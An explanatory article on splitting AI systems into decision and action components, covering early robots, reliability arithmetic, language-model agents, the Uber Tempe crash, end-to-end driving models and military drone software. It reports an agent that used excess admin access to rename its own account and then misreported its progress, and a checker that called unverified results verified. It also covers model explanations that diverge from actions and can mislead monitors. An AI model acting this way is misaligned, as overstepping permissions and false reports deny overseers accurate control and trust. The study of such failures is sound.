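# Combining AI decision-making and action-taking components, and how the combination fails

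## What separating decision from action means, and what passes between the two parts

Many artificial intelligence systems use one part to decide what to do and another to do it. In a self-driving car, one program picks a path and another controls the steering and brakes. A coding assistant pairs a language model, a program trained to produce text, with tools that edit files and run commands. Household robots and military drones also have some form of this division. Since the first mobile robots of the 1960s, engineers have argued about where to divide the two parts, how much should pass between them, and whether to separate them at all. The division matters because a system can fail where the parts meet, even when each part works as intended on its own.

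A delivery robot in an office building receives a typed request to fetch the parcel for room 12 from the loading bay. One program turns the request into steps: go to the loading bay, find the parcel with the right label, pick it up, and take it to room 12. This program is the *decision component*, the part of a system that chooses what to do. Another program, the *execution component*, turns those choices into effects. It converts "go to the loading bay" into wheel speeds, many times a second, and "pick it up" into gripper movements. The effects can also occur in software. A language model usually acts through a *tool call*, a structured command that makes other software do something, such as send a message or delete a database row. The *interface* is everything that passes between the two components, in either direction.

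The boundary between the two parts is partly a matter of convention. An order to go to the loading bay still leaves the control program to make a small decision, such as which side to pass a trolley on. "Decision" and "action" describe a relation between the parts, in which one settles a question and the other takes the answer as given.

### What crosses the interface

Four things cross it: commands, information about the state of the world, authority and feedback.

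A command is *feasible* if the execution component can carry it out in the present situation. If a parcel weighs twelve kilograms and the arm can lift only five, the command "pick it up" is infeasible, even though it is the right step in the plan. If the arm's limits appear only in the control software, the planning program will issue the same command again.

Information about the world can be out of date. For example, a robot's map may show a parcel on the shelf where it lay before a porter moved it. Every later step then uses the old position.

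*Authority* is what an execution component is technically able to do, whatever its orders are. People set it beforehand through keys, passwords and permissions, not through the messages between the two parts, and they often grant too much. For example, a robot's pass may open every door in the building when its errand needs only two. The excess does no harm while the commands are good, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. The standard remedy is *least privilege*, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs.

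*Feedback* is information about what happened, sent back to the decision component. It can be missing even when a report arrives. For example, a gripper may miss a parcel and close on air. The control program reports "gripper closed", and the planning program records the parcel as collected. The report is accurate, but it doesn't include whether the gripper is holding the parcel. The termination condition, which is the rule for when control returns from the execution component to the decision component, is therefore important.

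*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several of these failures occurred together. A language-model agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) worked in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, which gave it far more authority than it needed to ask a colleague a question. It opened the user administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name. Narrower permissions would presumably have prevented the renaming. The message to the wrong person is harder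 to excuse, because the agent's own observations contained the evidence of the mistake.

Wang and colleagues found unused evidence of this kind in most of the failures they examined. Of 95 failed runs, 68 contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and agents acted on it in only 7. Another language model annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand, so the exact shares are provisional. Still, they suggest that feedback helps only if it changes what the decision component does next.

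### Separate in the making, separate in operation

People who call two components separate may mean that different teams built them or that they run as separate processes. A system can have either property without the other. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes Alfred, a small wheeled robot whose components were separate only in operation. One person wrote all the code specific to its 1993 contest, but the fast control loop ran on a computer board in the robot's body and the planner ran on a laptop mounted on top, connected by a slow serial link. If a firm buys a navigation library and compiles it into its own program, the two components have different makers but run in one process, so a crash in either stops both.

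When the two parts are built separately, a team can test or replace its part without waiting for the other team. When they run separately, one part can carry on or stop the machine if the other stalls. For example, Alfred's control loop slowed the robot near obstacles and stopped it when a collision was close, whatever the laptop was doing. Runtime monitors, which are simple checkers that watch a complex component and can block it, also depend on running separately from it.

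The designers of a *jointly trained*, or end-to-end, system may keep distinct modules for decision and action, but they train them together, using errors in the final action to adjust all of them. The interface between the modules then carries whatever signals proved useful in training, and a person may not be able to read them.

A single language model that writes a plan and then issues tool calls has neither kind of separation, but what it does can still differ from what it says. The same process produces the plan and the tool calls, and the plan affects later actions only as text that the model reads back in. Nothing forces the actions to follow it. Wang and colleagues applied the label "reasoning-action mismatch" to 43 of their 95 failed runs. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and then reported the affected gyms as verified. *Plan adherence*, the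 degree to which the actions taken complete the steps of the stated plan, therefore has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the design.

### From sense-plan-act to three layers

Robot builders met most of these problems decades before language models. The best-known early machine is Shakey, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, developed at the Stanford Research Institute in California from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes five levels. The lowest was the vehicle itself. The next two were elementary actions, such as tilting the camera or rolling, and prepared routines, such as pushing an object. Above these were a planner called STRIPS, which combined routines into sequences, and an executive called PLANEX, which started the routines and monitored them. To make the surroundings easy for the camera, the researchers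 had Shakey move among blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white, on a floor chosen for its lack of markings.

Gat calls the dominant design of that period *sense-plan-act*. Sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and an execution system carried it out. Information flowed only in that direction. Researchers used this design because they thought the hard part was modeling the world and planning. Carrying out a plan seemed as easy as running a computer program, so until about 1985 research focused almost entirely on planning and world models.

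One-way flow describes the field's priorities better than it describes Shakey, the field's most famous robot. PLANEX tracked the state of the world and compared it with the preconditions of each upcoming step, according to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of lecture notes. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, a report from the institute that built Shakey, had already argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

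The weaknesses showed once robots left prepared rooms. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. When a step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried out the later steps in the wrong circumstances. This led to what Gat calls "running researcher syndrome", in which the researcher chases the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) objected to his colleagues' practice of arranging sensing, modelling, planning and execution in a chain. He argued that such a robot can't run until every link exists, and that a later change to one link must either leave its interfaces alone or spread to its neighbours. He instead divided the system into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and added a working behaviour. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching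 things, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. A higher layer took over by replacing a signal inside a lower one for a set time, while the lower layer otherwise kept running as before. Brooks called this design a *subsumption architecture*.

The interfaces between the robot's modules were deliberately poor. Modules sent short messages with no acknowledgement, and many got lost. The design compensated by monitoring the robot's behaviour. Faulty sonar readings sometimes produced an infeasible goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove up to the wall and stopped, because the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacle nearly cancelled out. No module reported a failure, but one detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for another goal. The physical robot ran under this control for a few hours in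 a laboratory and a machine room, and two people could herd it through doorways by walking at it. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) later argued more generally that the parts of a robot should each deal with the world directly and have little to do with one another. A robot built this way has little information that can become outdated, because it stores almost none about the world.

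The approach worked very well for moving about without collisions, but then progress stalled. Its most ambitious product was Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, and Gat could find no record of it completing a whole retrieval without a flaw. He quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had experimented with the design and found it "not sufficiently modular". Upper layers acted directly on the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had made a similar complaint about the chain.

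A robot called Tooth, finished in 1989, kept the layers but had the higher ones give advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. It fetched styrofoam cups through many dozens of trials without failing, but it could do nothing else unless someone rewrote its program. Around 1991, three groups working more or less independently arrived at the same solution to this limitation, the *three-layer architecture*. A fast controller links sensors to motors and stores almost nothing. A slow planner, which Gat calls the deliberator, searches and predicts. A sequencer between them picks which control routine should run now, using a memory of what has happened so far. The builders disagreed about which part was in charge. In one version the planner passes plans down to the sequencer, while in Gat's the sequencer queries the planner.

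The three-layer design makes the lowest layer responsible for feedback. Control routines on real robots will fail, so Gat asks that they "fail cognizantly", meaning that they detect their own failures and let the layers above respond. He demonstrated the design with Alfred, a robot that had to use a map to find its position in a maze, then search for a coffeepot and deliver it, at the 1993 contest. Alfred was the only robot to finish, although it had no sensor for coffeepots and somebody had to tell it when one was near. Its planner was a plain exhaustive search. One contest, reported by the robot's builder, is thin evidence for an architecture, but it does show that the planner can be simple when the layers beneath it are dependable.

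The question has long applied to software agents as well as robots. Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for studying agents, partly because experiments there cost less. Language-model agents now work in those environments.

### The arithmetic of composition

A simple calculation shows how much reliability a system can lose when good parts are combined. Suppose the decision component produces a correct plan with probability p, the plan has n steps, and the execution component completes each step with probability q. The job succeeds only if the plan is right and every step works:

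P(success) = p × q^n

If p = 0.95, q = 0.98 and n = 20, then q^n is about 0.67 and p × q^n is about 0.63. Two components that look good on their own therefore make a system that fails more than one job in three. Most of the loss comes from the steps. A perfect planner would raise the success rate only to 0.67, whereas halving each step's failure rate, from 2% to 1%, would raise it to 0.78.

Now add feedback. Suppose the system notices 90% of failed steps and retries each of those once. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, come to notice and succeed at the second:

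q′ = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.998

Over twenty steps with the same planner, retries raise success to about 0.91. A detector that noticed only half the failures would give 0.77, about the same as halving the execution component's faults. Retries can't fix a wrong plan, so success can't exceed 0.95, and at 0.91 wrong plans account for more than half of the remaining failures.

If the plan is correct, solving the same formula for length gives the longest job that a system can finish at a chosen success rate s: n = ln s / ln q. For a 50% success rate, this is 34 steps at q = 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and about 690 at 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tests, can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. They add that real models' step accuracy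 varies and that models may correct their own mistakes.

All of this assumes that steps succeed or fail independently of one another. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption directly. The team works at Postman, which makes tools for programming interfaces, and its benchmark has models carry out jobs by calling simulated web services. Each subtask appears both alone and within a chain, so the team could multiply the separate success rates and compare the product with the actual success rate for the chain. For chains of 20 subtasks, pooled over 19 models, the predicted success rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. (These figures leave out two simulated environments whose 20-subtask chains no model passed.) Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the end of a chain and the earlier results it depends on. The rest plausibly comes from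 correlation, since a model that copes with the early subtasks in an environment tends to cope with the later ones.

Correlation can have that effect even if the average step does not improve. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with q = 1, and half are hard, with q = 0.96. The average q is still 0.98, but twenty steps now succeed 72% of the time instead of 67%, because the failures are concentrated in the hard jobs.

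Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate, because an early mistake that nobody corrects makes later steps harder. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests this may be why long runs stay free of error less often than a constant failure rate would predict. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent steps as only a useful baseline and describes a pattern in which runs either go well or derail badly. These findings are compatible, because differences between jobs raise the average success rate above the formula's prediction, while errors that spread within a job push it below. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each system.

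The retry calculation also assumes that a failed step leaves everything as it was. A robot that drops a parcel can pick it up again, but the contents may be broken. Wang and colleagues note that a software agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat actions that had already gone through, including payments. Ordinary programs guard against this by recognising duplicate requests. A language model writes its request afresh each time, possibly in different words, so the duplicate may not be recognised.

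Noticing a failure also doesn't guarantee repairing it. Something flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often repairs work in general, but it does show that a second attempt can start from the same false belief as the first.

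### Modularity, oversight and reliability

Three aims are at stake when engineers separate decision from action or join them.

*Modularity* means that people can build, test and replace one part without reworking the other. It depends more on the interface between the parts than on the number of parts. Critics of the subsumption architecture found that its layers, though distinct, could not be designed independently.

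*Oversight* means that a person, or a program outside the component being overseen, can see what the system is about to do and stop it before it takes effect. A readable plan helps only if the actions follow it. The decision component also must not be able to override a stop.

*Reliability* means that the whole system does its task every time, which is a stricter requirement than being able to do it. Wan and colleagues ran each task five times. The 19 models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as passed if any attempt succeeded, but between 42% and 86% when all five had to succeed. The second count is the relevant one for a system whose actions have lasting effects, because its failed attempts have effects too.

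The aims can conflict. A narrow interface makes parts easier to replace and commands easier to inspect, but it may omit details that the execution component needs, such as the planner's confidence that the parcel was on that shelf. Joint training can pass such details along, but people may be unable to read the resulting interface. A checker that halts the robot whenever something is uncertain helps with oversight, but it also leaves parcels undelivered in the loading bay.

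## Self-driving cars: from Uber's 2018 crash to jointly trained driving models

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but the car still hit her at 39 mph.

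### How changing labels hid a moving person

Uber's software worked in stages. Radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) detected an object, and the software labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It also assigned a goal to objects with some labels. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the planned steering and speed.

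When a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left. The system recorded the following:

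| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the lane to the left |
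| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

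The car slowed slightly before the last second because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because of the woman.

She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, and it couldn't estimate her direction from the single position that remained. Whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to estimate her movement again, the goal it assigned to that label was to travel along the road.

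If the software had predicted at first detection that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, the car could have stopped in time by braking steadily at about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the hardest braking that Uber's software allowed. A person crossing mid-block was not unusual. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

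### One second without braking

The software finally located the woman in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Its rules classed this as an emergency because avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed.

In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which was called *action suppression*, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the second began and less than 4 metres from her when it ended.

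The software then applied another rule, which allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding the limits. Otherwise, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The collision was by then unavoidable, so the car didn't brake hard.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding the collision already required braking beyond the limits, so the software would have gone straight to the alarm and the gradual slowdown. Under the jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes also needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted deceleration, longer than the time left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car that braked at once, within both limits, would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the jerk limit of 20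 that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms. A developmental system sometimes detects a hazard that isn't there, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false braking, but they show the risk from traffic behind a test car. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, because together they removed protection that other parts of the system then had to provide.

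Engineers used the delay to make the brakes less sensitive to perception errors, but at Tempe those errors had already used up most of the available time.

### The second braking system and the operator

The Volvo had left the factory with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent it commands. Two independent controllers with unclear priority over one set of brakes can be a hazard, so disabling one would have been defensible if the other could do the same job. But Uber's system braked less hard than Volvo's and did not brake to soften an unavoidable impact.

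Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and braking system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo produced these results itself and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo specified the system's pedestrian function. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

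With Volvo's system off, the operator was the main safeguard. Uber expected her to notice an emergency and take control. The software gave her no signal when action suppression began, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. She could interrupt the car, but it wasn't designed to wait for her approval.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show, and a camera in the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

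This kind of inattention is predictable. Investigators cited research on *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor a machine less closely the more reliable it is. Uber had also weakened the safeguard of human monitoring. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, partly to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

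### Two failures, and what Uber changed

From 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact, the failure was in perception and prediction. The software detected an object but predicted its path incorrectly, and better brakes would not have helped because they received no command to act. The failure between decision and brakes came afterwards, when the software had correctly identified a collision course but the rules on its own output kept it from braking hard.

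Volvo's simulation helps separate the effects of Uber's prediction failure from those of its braking rules. Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Even with recognition that late, a system free to brake at full force could have prevented the death. Uber's prediction failure made an easy stop into an emergency, and its braking rules then kept the car from slowing much before impact.

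The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. These failings help explain why so much depended on the operator, who was the last safeguard to fail. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

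Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had made these changes:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk.
- Action suppression is gone. The software brakes in an emergency even if it can only reduce the force of the impact.
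- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed on which system has priority in which circumstances.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

Uber had already planned some technical changes before the crash, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation. When the company replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber also said that false alarms had not increased without action suppression, but this claim covers only driving at up to 25 mph. Unnecessary braking is less violent at those speeds, and braking too late is less likely to kill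 someone, so the claim doesn't settle whether the engineers were wrong to worry about false alarms at 45 mph.

### Training the parts together

Uber's engineers had designed the interfaces between their stages by hand. One stage passed on a label, and the next passed on a set of predicted paths. Many developers have since moved to joint training, in which a neural network takes in sensor data and produces a path for the car. Training adjusts all parts of the network to reduce the gap between this path and the one a human driver took.

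NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, argues for joint training in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It says joint training removes the hand-made interfaces between modules, so developers can optimise the whole system for driving and improve it by adding data. In a modular design, a team may spend months making labels more accurate without changing how the car drives.

The parts of a jointly trained system usually pass each other an *embedding*, a long list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had to choose one of four labels for what it detected, and every later step depended on that choice. An embedding can instead carry the equivalent of "something the size of a person, moving left to right at walking pace, possibly with a bicycle" without settling what the thing is, though a given network might not have learned to do this. NVIDIA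 itself describes jointly trained systems as fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where examples are scarce.

Jointly trained driving models are harder to inspect. Investigators could explain the Tempe crash to within tenths of a second because the software had recorded a readable label and a predicted path at each step. People can't read an embedding this way. An investigator could see that the network received images of a woman and produced a path that ran into her, but would need further tools to find out what went wrong in between.

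Joint training also makes faults harder to repair. Uber could change the rule that discarded earlier positions and then replay the crash. Developers of a jointly trained system would more likely add examples of people crossing mid-block and retrain it, which can alter the car's behaviour in situations that don't involve pedestrians. They would then have to retest all of the car's behaviour. They also cannot easily replace one module, because the modules connected to it have been trained to work with its particular outputs.

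Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end, whose components exchange embeddings. The model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which other software can check while the car is driving. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the company's head of machine-learning platforms, shows the main parts: an encoder that merges sensor data, a vision-language model (which handles both images and text), and a decoder that produces driving actions and predictions about other road users.

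The structured descriptions restore only some of what joint training removes, because a network can describe a pedestrian correctly in one output and still produce a bad path in another.

Waymo's cars therefore carry a separate validation layer that checks every trajectory the main system proposes, an instance of a runtime monitor. Waymo (2026) argues that pure end-to-end systems, which turn raw images directly into steering commands, risk failures that nobody can explain. The company calls the validation layer non-negotiable for cars at "L4", the level of automation at which no human has to stand ready to take over. Uber's car passed the emergency to its operator, which an L4 car cannot do. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still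 hallucinate".

Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because if a single end-to-end model were enough, newer rivals could quickly catch up with its more than 15 years of work. Its safety record is still some evidence for its approach. According to Tsui's slides, Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, and had at least 82% fewer crashes than average human drivers in each of three categories: crashes with airbag deployments, injuries and serious injuries. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the validation layer contributes. That layer is also AI-based and will make mistakes. If it intervenes too readily, the car brakes for hazards that aren't there, which is the problem that led Uber to add its delay.

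### What a recorded drive leaves out

The cheapest way to test a driving model is to replay recorded drives, called *open-loop* testing. The model receives the recorded camera footage, proposes a path for the next few seconds, and is scored on how close that path is to the human driver's. The recording then continues unchanged, regardless of what the model proposed. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the model's path, either in a simulator or on a road, so the model's choices affect what the cameras record next.

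Suppose a model drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second. In a replay, each new test starts from the human driver's position, so the drift doesn't build up from one test to the next. The average error over a six-second path is about 30 centimetres, which is better than the best six-second score in *Alpamayo-R1*, 64 centimetres. If the same model controls a car and never corrects itself, the car is a metre off course after ten seconds, which in many lanes puts a wheel over the line. The car's cameras also now capture the road from an angle that rarely occurs in human driving, so the model's training has prepared it poorly to steer back.

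The scoring also distorts the results. NVIDIA's main open-loop measure lets the model propose six paths and scores only the one closest to the human driver's, although a car can follow only one. Any measure based on distance from the human's path also penalises safe paths that differ from it, and may give only a small penalty to a slight deviation that causes a collision.

NVIDIA's own results show how much tests on recorded drives and tests in closed-loop simulation can differ. The company compared two ways of generating a path, using models of the same size trained on the same data. One generated the path as a sequence of discrete symbols. The other used *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps into a smooth path. On recorded drives, flow matching was only about 5% closer to the human driver's path. In closed-loop simulation, it covered 1.27 kilometres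 between incidents, compared with 0.59 for the symbol-based method, excluding incidents in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Simulators also have limits. In NVIDIA's, the other cars and pedestrians follow their recorded tracks, so they don't brake or swerve in response to the test car. The simulator builds its images from real recordings, and the images become less reliable as the car leaves the original route, so the researchers excluded incidents more than 4 metres from it. The main comparison used 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes of driving. A model that reasons in words before it drives left the road in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for a model that only produces paths. The reasoning model had close encounters in 3% of scenarios, compared with 4% for the other model, a difference well within the margin of error.

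### When the explanation and the path disagree

The reasoning model in that comparison is Alpamayo-R1 itself, an attempt to recover some of the readability that joint training loses. A vision-language model takes the camera images and writes a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A separate module, the action expert, then uses the vision-language model's internal state, including the explanation, to produce a path for about the next six seconds. The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds. Writing the explanation takes 70 of those, during which a car at 40 mph travels a little over a metre.

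The two modules are only partly trained together. The vision-language model learns to predict explanations and paths in one sequence, with the path written as symbols. When the researchers train the action expert, which produces the path the car follows, they block its errors from changing the vision-language model. The vision-language model therefore isn't corrected when the action expert's path is wrong, even though it writes the explanation.

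NVIDIA measured how often the path matched the explanation. A program translated each path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. A case counted as agreement only if speed and steering both matched. Explanations that the program could not interpret counted as disagreement. Another AI model graded the explanations from 0 to 5 against a reference. The results below are for a small version of the model:

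| Training | Explanation grade | Agreement with path | Average distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

After training by imitation alone, nearly four in ten of the model's explanations did not match its path. In one example, the text correctly called for the car to stop at a sign and then accelerate, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. Rewarding good explanations made the text much better, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have concluded that the model had improved. But its paths agreed with the text less than before and were slightly further from the human driver's.

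Directly rewarding agreement raised it to 0.85. But the reward and the test appear to use the same matching rules, so the model may have learned to satisfy those rules without becoming consistent in ways they miss. Agreement also doesn't show that the stated reason produced the path. A car may slow down as its explanation describes, but because of a shadow on the road rather than the pedestrian mentioned in the explanation.

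The reward for safe paths cut close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7% but hardly changed the distance from the human path, which is more evidence that closeness to a human driver is a poor measure of safety. After this training, about one case in six still counted as a mismatch between the explanation and the trajectory. A monitor that read only the explanations could approve a manoeuvre that the car was not about to make, which is a reason to check the trajectory itself, as Waymo does.

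## Uncrewed combat aircraft: mission software and flight software from different companies

The US Air Force buys decision-making and action-taking software from different companies, whereas Waymo trains the two together and then checks the result with separate software. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. In the tests of early 2026, General Atomics and Anduril supplied the aircraft and the software that keeps them flying, while Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supplied the software that determines how to carry out a mission.

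In the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying fighters for the Air Force, explained how the software is divided. *Flight autonomy* covers the safety-critical software and the basic functions of flying. *Mission autonomy* does what a pilot would otherwise do, such as applying tactics. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the aircraft, called mission autonomy "the pilot in the seat".

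An order to the uncrewed jet passes through two interfaces. A fighter pilot enters it on a tablet, and a data link carries it to the jet's mission autonomy. If the order is to patrol an area, the mission autonomy picks the manoeuvres and passes them to the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engine. The mission autonomy is therefore the execution component for the pilot and the decision component for the flight autonomy. The data link also carries feedback to the pilot, who can compare what the jet is doing with the order.

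### A government-owned interface

The two kinds of software connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard. Any compliant mission software must be able to connect to the flight software of any compliant aircraft. The Air Force wants to avoid "vendor lock", in which a company becomes hard to replace because it controls the connection to everything else.

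A shared interface also saves work. Three aircraft and six software packages would need 18 connections if companies built one for every pair. With a common standard, each aircraft and each package needs only one, for a total of nine.

Estimates of the remaining work differ. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page on the government's portal for the standard, says software can move between aircraft in "hours rather than months". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Ben Bradley of Shield AI said integrating its software with a new aircraft takes weeks. The portal's figure may cover only the connection itself. A standard message can carry the command "turn at 6 g" to any aircraft, but some aircraft may be unable to make the turn. Either the mission software has to store each aircraft's limits, or the flight software has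 to report them.

The Air Force made the technical standards public in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Companies outside the programme can now build to them too.

### What the February flights tested

In early February 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew with Collins' mission software, Sidekick. According to the company, someone at a ground console switched the autonomy on, and an operator sent the jet mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. Taylor reports the company's statement in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*.

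On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's software, Hivemind. After the aircraft took off and reached a set point, Hivemind was switched on and performed a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched to its own mission software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the jet landed. This account comes from Jason Levin, an Anduril executive quoted in The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026).

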